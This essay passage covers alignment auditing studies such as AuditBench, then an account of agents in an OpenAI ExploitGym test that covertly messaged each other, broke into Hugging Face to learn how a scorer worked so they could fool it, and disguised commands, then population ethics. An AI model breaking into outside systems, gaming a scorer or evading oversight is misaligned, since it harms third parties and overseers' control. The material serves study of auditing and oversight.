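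Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, a success rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The same auditors can't play again to narrow it because they now know the answer. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, which lets auditors question a model but not look inside it, was not enough. The two games used different faults, so comparing them can't show how much access to a model's internals helps.

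Researchers can run AI agents through the same game as many times as they like. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent the model from Marks's game and tools for chatting with it, analysing data and inspecting its internals. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. If the attempts had been independent and pooling had kept every right answer, four agents would have been enough to reach 43%. So the agents probably got stuck on the same wrong ideas, or the pooling step discarded right ones.

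### Fifty-six models

AuditBench is a larger collection of such games. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3. One copy flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with either example conversations or documents describing the model behaving like this. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, again in two ways, which made 56 models in all.

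The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the auditor sees | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model's replies | 35.5% |
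| Text completion, with a helper | How the model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User turns, with a helper | Messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a helper | Replies that have to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Petri | Transcripts from an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Replies while the tool pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

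The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. Without the helper, the first three tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor hardly used them. The auditor never tried text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity gave little or no help on average. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, and slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. In some cases they made a large difference. With chat alone, the auditor identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight of 16 with a tool that splits the model's internal activity into labelled features, which showed features about regulation and criticism of governments. But two of the helper tools led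 to success in 15 of 16 attempts without looking inside the model.

Evidence about the training data could be just as useful. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it often wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

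Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy. Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the auditor who read them mistook it for sycophancy. People who saw KataGo lose a ring of stones had an easier task, because the program had already lost the game and they only had to explain why.

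AuditBench doesn't measure how well people would do with the same tools. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because every model in it has a planted fault and an auditor gets ten guesses, nine of which can be wrong without penalty. Some false alarms did occur under honesty steering, when models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted effort on them.

### Faults that nobody planted

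Someone auditing a new system doesn't know whether it has a hidden fault, so she has to decide what an unsuccessful search means. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all models have a hidden fault and that she never reports one in a sound model. With text completion and a helper, the AI auditor found 86.6% of the faults in the easiest group of models. At that rate, finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 12%. On the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate finding nothing lowers the probability only to 44%. The researchers trained the two groups differently, and an auditor of a new system can't tell which group it resembles.

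A planted behaviour also has a short description, which the judge needs to mark the guesses. Some structural errors can be described just as briefly once somebody has found them. The error in Hibbard's proposal, for example, could be described as "it scores the world by smiles". Others, such as the reward models' preference for common words, would be much harder to guess. Sheshadri and colleagues add that deliberately training in a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed gradually.

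Unplanned errors may be easier to find in one respect, though. Before the training against confession, many of the AuditBench models readily described their behaviour when asked. A sincerely mistaken machine might be just as open, so an auditor could learn a lot by asking for its conclusions. She would still need to ask about the right situation, as Delphi's users did when they asked about genocide that creates jobs.

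Models sometimes recognise tests, which makes good behaviour during an audit less reassuring. To study this ability, researchers have built models that have it, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite one by Hua and colleagues (2025). The model that flattered only Anthropic's researchers is a small-scale example of the problem, because its behaviour depended on who seemed to be asking. If a model behaves well whenever it detects an audit, an auditor can question it at length without learning how it behaves otherwise.

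### The alarms before and after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, people had to investigate misbehaviour that nobody had planted. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People noticed something wrong several times:

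| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanning OpenAI's research network and leaving one another messages | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents in control of an internal software store | Took the store offline, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Intruders at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access, and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
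| 19 July | Unusual account activity at OpenAI | Investigated, without yet seeing a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, made the link and began containment |

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). From those events, Hugging Face could tell what the intruder had done on its servers, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

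The alarms all concerned effects or methods. On 27 June, the responders knew that the agents were sending messages they were not supposed to send, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see the significance of the messages at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

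As critics, the responders raised an alarm and then dismissed it. A person who sees a strange action also has to decide whether it matters, and some hacking looks normal during a test of hacking ability.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI then invited outsiders to work out why the agents had done it. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before acting.

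To check whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, the records were not entirely trustworthy, because in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had disguised some of what it was running. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out better disguises.

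Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI analysts, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, and the analyst describing this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved. METR found no specific case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

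Even careful human readers misunderstood basic things. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appears throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others.

### What the agents were after

Press accounts in July explained the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation.

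METR read the aim differently. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret code that would prove success on any task, but they didn't submit it because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The AI analysts found that, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

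METR's reading seems better, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But that reading depends on labels that the investigators had no time to check in detail, and METR says the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI has some evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to look for a way round the test, though it fits either account of what they wanted from Hugging Face.

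The disagreement affects the repair, though it made no difference to stopping the attack. Hiding the solutions better would hinder agents trying to get answers but do little about agents trying to deceive a scorer.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code. They had recognised that they were being tested but wrongly feared that a scorer would check the transcripts. Nobody could have inferred this from the damage at Hugging Face.

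### An objection the agents had already considered

Almost anyone at OpenAI would have immediately rejected the alien conclusion that an agent should break into a company's servers to find out how a test is marked. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR found that many agents acknowledged in their own records that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

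The agents' scruples were inconsistent. One agent asked the others whether it could politely email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, refused permission because this would be social engineering, and the first agent complied.

This case is therefore weak evidence that people can see errors that an AI cannot. The system contained the knowledge that people would object, and acted against it. The case better fits Dragan's worry about a robot that knows to leave the house of cards alone but is rewarded in training for something else. OpenAI found that models had sometimes been rewarded during training for getting round a task's intended limits, and that this behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

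The incident offers some support for Dragan's expectation that people will get many chances to object. The agents wrote their plans down openly. When they discussed falsifying records, it was to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The people who could have stopped the agents read their objectionable reasoning only after the attack.

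### Actions that cannot be undone

The hit rate in the veto rule should count only errors caught before they do harm, because a later warning can't prevent it. In the earlier invented example, a critic flagged half of the harmful proposals, and the average proposal was worth about −0.12. If four in five of her warnings about harmful proposals come too late, her effective hit rate is 0.1 and the average falls to about −0.92, not much better than the −1.02 without a critic.

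OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had shut the agents out after about two days, but they had gone from their first foothold to administrative control of several systems in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials afterwards, but it couldn't undo the copying of private data. Some actions that a value model might recommend would be much harder to reverse than that.

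OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but the company is judging the monitor on an incident it already understands, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test run.

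The change in what happens after an alert may matter more. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. The agents would then stop unless a person could justify letting them continue, whereas in June they continued because nobody saw a reason to stop them. Even 30 minutes is too long if an action is instantaneous and permanent, so such actions need approval beforehand.

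Whoever gives that approval will rarely know what the agent is trying to achieve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's acknowledgment that a full inquiry into an agent's reasons could take weeks or months. The approver doesn't always need to know those reasons. Someone who had seen an agent about to enter another company's servers could have refused without having heard of the scorer. Refusing is harder when the action looks ordinary and only the aim is strange, because the approver has nothing to object to until the agent's reasons are known.

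## The repugnant conclusion and the evidence of absurdity in ethics

When a Go program loses a ring of stones, everyone can see that it misjudged the position, but moral philosophers have no final score to settle their disagreements. They often test a theory of value by working out its implications, and many reject a theory that implies something absurd. This method works only if people seldom find true conclusions absurd. A well-known test case comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

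### From ten billion people to ten trillion

The total view ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. Suppose a number can express how well a life goes, positive for lives worth living and negative for lives worse than nothing. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of 10¹², and ten trillion people at welfare 0.2 have a total of 2 × 10¹². The total view therefore ranks the second population higher, although its members' lives are barely worth living. However good life is in the smaller population, a population like the second one ranks higher if it is large enough. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

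Giving up the total view doesn't remove the problem. In *Overpopulation and the quality of life*, Parfit (2004) reaches the same conclusion through the mere addition paradox. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make the world worse. If the worse off then gain more than the better off lose, the world seems to improve. Repeating these steps enough times leads from the small, happy population to the enormous one.

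Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, needs only two steps. Here is his argument with the numbers changed to match the example above:

| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1.00 × 10¹² | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 101, and 9.99 trillion more at 0.05 | 1.51 × 10¹² | 0.15 |
| Z | The same 10 trillion, all at 0.2 | 2.00 × 10¹² | 0.2 |

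A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the added people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because its total and average welfare are higher and everyone in it is equally well off. If both judgments are right and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A.

Each premise is hard to reject. Parfit had suggested that A+ might be neither better than A, worse than A, nor exactly as good. Huemer answers this by making the original people slightly happier in A+, so that everyone who exists in either world would prefer A+ out of self-interest. Anyone who denies that Z is better than A+ would apparently have to think that equality makes things worse. Without transitivity, someone could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and she would pay a little for each swap until she was back where she started with less money.

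The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that this problem affects utilitarians and anyone else who thinks we have some obligation to make the world better when we can do so without breaking promises or violating rights.

### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

Parfit found the repugnant conclusion unacceptable, as many philosophers do, and spent much of his career looking for a theory that avoids it. The theories he and others have tried have other implications that are at least as hard to accept.

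One could rank populations by average welfare. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 99.9, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to 95.5. By this ranking, it is therefore better to add someone whose life is worse than nothing than to add 100 people with good lives. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

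Another option is to subtract a critical level, such as 10, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. A life at 3, which is slightly worth living, then counts as −7, and a tormented life at −100 counts as −110. A hundred million people at 3 total −700 million, while a million people at −100 total −110 million, so the theory implies that the tormented population is better.

Jan Narveson argued instead that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. Huemer replies with a case in which everyone already alive gains slightly and ten billion new people live in constant agony. On Narveson's view this change counts as an improvement, because it benefits the existing people and is not worse for the new ones, who would otherwise not exist.

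Parfit was drawn to perfectionism, which holds that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if people gain a great deal overall. But he accepted that Haydn's music is only slightly worse than Mozart's, so it is hard to see why no amount of Haydn could make up for losing Mozart. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin instead deny that "better than" is transitive.

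A theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion in its original form may still have the feature people dislike about it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a trillion people have already lived at welfare −1. Adding ten billion people at 100 would bring the average over all of history to 0, while adding ten trillion people at 0.2 would bring it to about 0.09. The average view therefore also ranks the enormous, barely happy population higher.

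### Why no theory passes every test

Philosophers and economists have proved that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, summarise a 1989 proof by Yew-Kwang Ng that any plausible ranking of populations either implies the repugnant conclusion, sometimes counts it as worse to add people with good lives, or sometimes prefers a less equal population with lower average wellbeing. Arrhenius proved a series of such impossibility theorems, in which conditions that each seem compelling can't all be satisfied, so every theory has to violate at least one.

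A person who finds Z absurd is therefore right that something in the set is wrong, but her reaction doesn't identify which part. Suppose she is 95% sure of each of Huemer's three premises and 95% sure that Z is not better than A. She can't be right about all four. If exactly one is false, and she has no further evidence, each has a 25% chance of being the false one. If she started only 80% sure about Z, which is still a strong conviction but weaker than her confidence in each premise, the chance that she is wrong about Z rises to about 61%. These percentages are illustrative and treat the four beliefs as independent.

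She could also conclude that there are no truths to find here. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) reject that inference in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They think that the conflict between plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense, although there may be other reasons.

### Explaining the reaction away

Torbjörn Tännsjö and Huemer accept the repugnant conclusion. The mere addition argument is not enough to defend it, because an opponent can reply that the absurdity of Z shows that one of the argument's premises is false. They therefore also offer debunking arguments, which explain why people would find Z worse than A whether or not it is.

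Huemer suggests four causes:

- People imagine living in each world and prefer A, which leaves out everyone who would exist only in Z.
- They can't imagine very large numbers. A billion years of pleasure hardly seems more attractive than a million.
- They underestimate what small amounts add up to. If someone could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half 50 times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but Huemer expects most people to guess less than 100 feet.
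- They can't easily tell a life that is barely worth living from one that is slightly worse than nothing.

In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) recommends what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which people learn where an intuition comes from and see whether it survives. It may disappear, or it may remain but no longer count as evidence, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who understands refraction.

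Tännsjö offers new versions of the two worlds to bring this about. In one, A is a happy end to life on Earth, which comes soon because people use up all the resources, while Z is millions more years of generations living modestly. In another, A contains ten billion contented blue whales and Z contains ordinary people who are anxious or grieving for a third of their lives. He doubts that Z seems worse in these versions. But the first adds the prospect of extinction, and in the second, preferring A means preferring whales to human beings. If the intuition weakens, these additions may be the reason, so the examples are weaker evidence than he thinks.

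Other philosophers dispute the argument from large numbers. Mogensen (2022) examines the experimental evidence, including studies of how people respond to rising numbers of deaths, and finds the case for distrusting intuitions about large numbers unconvincing. *Intuitions about large number cases* considers whether enough mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, could be worse than two years of torture for one person. It argues that people have decent intuitive support for answering no, which doesn't require them to imagine a huge number.

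Huemer also relies on an intuition about large numbers when he rejects the critical-level theory for ranking a vast population of slightly good lives below a million horrible ones. He can reply that we don't need to picture the vast population to see that adding up good lives shouldn't produce something worse than torment. That is fair, but a defender of A could similarly say that adding up trivial goods shouldn't produce something better than ten billion wonderful lives. This second claim is less secure, because small amounts do add up in other cases, but it shows that large numbers alone don't discredit an intuition.

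Tännsjö acknowledges that debunking, if it succeeds, removes a piece of evidence against Z but provides none in its favour. The case for Z still depends on the premises.

### A statement with 29 signatories

The 2021 statement by Zuber and colleagues, published in *Utilitas*, has 29 signatories, including Tännsjö, Ng and John Broome, who had also warned against intuitions about large numbers. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that the theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion and leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

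Their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition. Others note that the vast population may never be possible, so theories that disagree about Z could still recommend the same action in every real choice. Still others doubt that "a life worth living" means anything definite until one has chosen a theory.

The statement is good evidence that informed people no longer treat the absurdity of Z as conclusive, but it can't show what proportion of philosophers think so, because only people who agreed with it had reason to sign. The signatories also quote a late paper in which Parfit called part of his earlier reasoning a "mistake". His reason was that strong arguments can't be rejected merely because their conclusions are implausible. The signatories add that he might never have accepted their three claims.

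### Asking people who are not philosophers

Most of this debate rests on the intuitions of people who have read the arguments. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked other people about simpler cases in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. Several of their questions come close to the repugnant conclusion, but none test it directly, because none of the populations they described had welfare just above zero.

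In one experiment, 213 Americans compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at welfare 100 with a larger one at a lower level. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. A rating of 1 means that the smaller civilisation is definitely better, 7 that the larger one is, and 4 that they are equally good:

| Larger civilisation | Gut reaction | Reflection |
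|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants gave some weight to both total and average welfare. They accepted a small drop in average welfare in exchange for 100 times as many people. But on average they preferred 1,000 people at welfare level 100 to a billion people at level 50, even though the larger population's total welfare is 500,000 times as large. Caviola and colleagues think it likely that people would also prefer A to a world like Z.

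Another experiment, with 482 participants, tested mere addition directly. About half compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with one that had another 1,000 people at level 10, living too far away for the two groups ever to meet. They preferred the civilisation without the extra people, with average ratings of 2.71 from gut reaction and 3.39 after reflection. So the first step of Parfit's argument doesn't seem acceptable to everyone, at least when they see the two populations side by side. Huemer's version might be more acceptable, since it also makes the original people happier.

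The other half judged unhappy populations, and their answers are harder to defend. Given a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, and one that also had another 1,000 people at −90, participants leaned towards the larger one. The extra people raise the average but nearly double the total suffering. Yet when asked in general terms about creating unhappy people who are less unhappy than average, participants rated it as bad (3.31, where 4 is neutral). About 35% of those asked about unhappy populations rejected such additions in general but favoured them in the concrete comparisons.

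David Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations of the research for the Unjournal, called it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about people's intuitions in general. All nine samples were American. The researchers also excluded 26% of the participants recruited for the experiment on larger civilisations and 21% of those for the one on mere addition, mainly because they failed attention or comprehension checks or rejected the assumptions.

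### A parody of women's rights

In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. Thomas Taylor, an English translator of Plato, answered the same year with an anonymous parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He argued that if her reasoning were sound, it would give rights to animals too. He expected readers to find this ridiculous and conclude that the case for women's rights was unsound.

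Philosophers who reject the total view because it favours Z argue in the same way. They derive a conclusion from a theory and reject the theory because the conclusion seems absurd. Taylor used this method to discredit an argument that nearly everyone now thinks was broadly right. The conclusion he presented as absurd also seems much less absurd today, since many people believe that animals have rights of some kind, and many countries have laws against cruelty to them.

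Taylor's inference was weak as well. Wollstonecraft relied heavily on women's capacity for reason, and that argument doesn't extend to a horse. An argument from the capacity to suffer does extend to animals, but it supports a right to protection from cruelty, which hardly seems absurd today. A critic who rejects a theory because its conclusion seems absurd therefore also needs to check whether the theory implies that conclusion.

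Taylor's parody is one remembered mistake, so it can't show how often such reactions are wrong. Present-day readers also judge him by their own moral views, which later generations may correct.

### What makes a reaction better evidence

A reaction is better evidence if it survives reflection, and the intuition against Z only partly does. In the experiment with larger civilisations, participants who were told to think harder, but not shown the arguments, moved towards the total view, although they still leaned against a billion people at 50. Among philosophers who know the arguments well, Parfit continued to find Z hard to accept, though he conceded that it is less repugnant if its people keep a little of the best things in life. Tännsjö and Huemer either changed their minds or never shared the intuition. Taylor's reaction presumably survived his own reflection, because he wrote a pamphlet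 about it. It failed once people with other experiences and arguments had examined it, which is a much harder test than thinking alone.

Agreement across groups provides some of that test, but only if the groups could have disagreed. Many of Taylor's readers probably laughed, and those with political power had an interest in keeping women and animals subordinate. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues found few differences between demographic groups, but they can't show whether people outside the United States feel the same. For the repugnant conclusion, the people with the most at stake are those who would exist only in Z, and nobody can ask them. Huemer tries to take their side into account by arguing that they would be glad to exist, but philosophers disagree about whether their gladness counts in favour of creating them.

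It also matters whether a known bias explains the reaction. In Taylor's case, self-interest and habit are enough to explain it. In the case of Z, the experiments partly test whether the reaction comes from a failure to grasp large numbers. Participants preferred 1,000 people at 100 even to 100,000 at 50, and 100,000 people would fit in a large stadium, so unimaginable numbers can't be the whole cause. But making the larger population 10,000 times bigger raised its average rating by less than 0.3 points. People who can't grasp large numbers would respond this way, but so would people who think that no number of mediocre lives can outweigh a few excellent ones.

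Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the preference either. In another experiment, 427 participants compared 4,000 people at 60 with 6,000 at 40, and 398 others compared 4,000 people at −60 with 6,000 at −40. The totals are equal in each pair, but only 47% of all the participants recognised this. Those who got all the sums right showed the same preference for the higher average.

By these standards, the intuition against Z is a good reason to examine the total view closely, but only weak evidence for rejecting it outright. The reaction against creating ten billion people in constant agony so that others can be slightly happier is much stronger evidence. It survives careful thought, and both defenders and opponents of the repugnant conclusion share it. It also doesn't depend on a failure to imagine large numbers, since people would react the same way to only ten victims.
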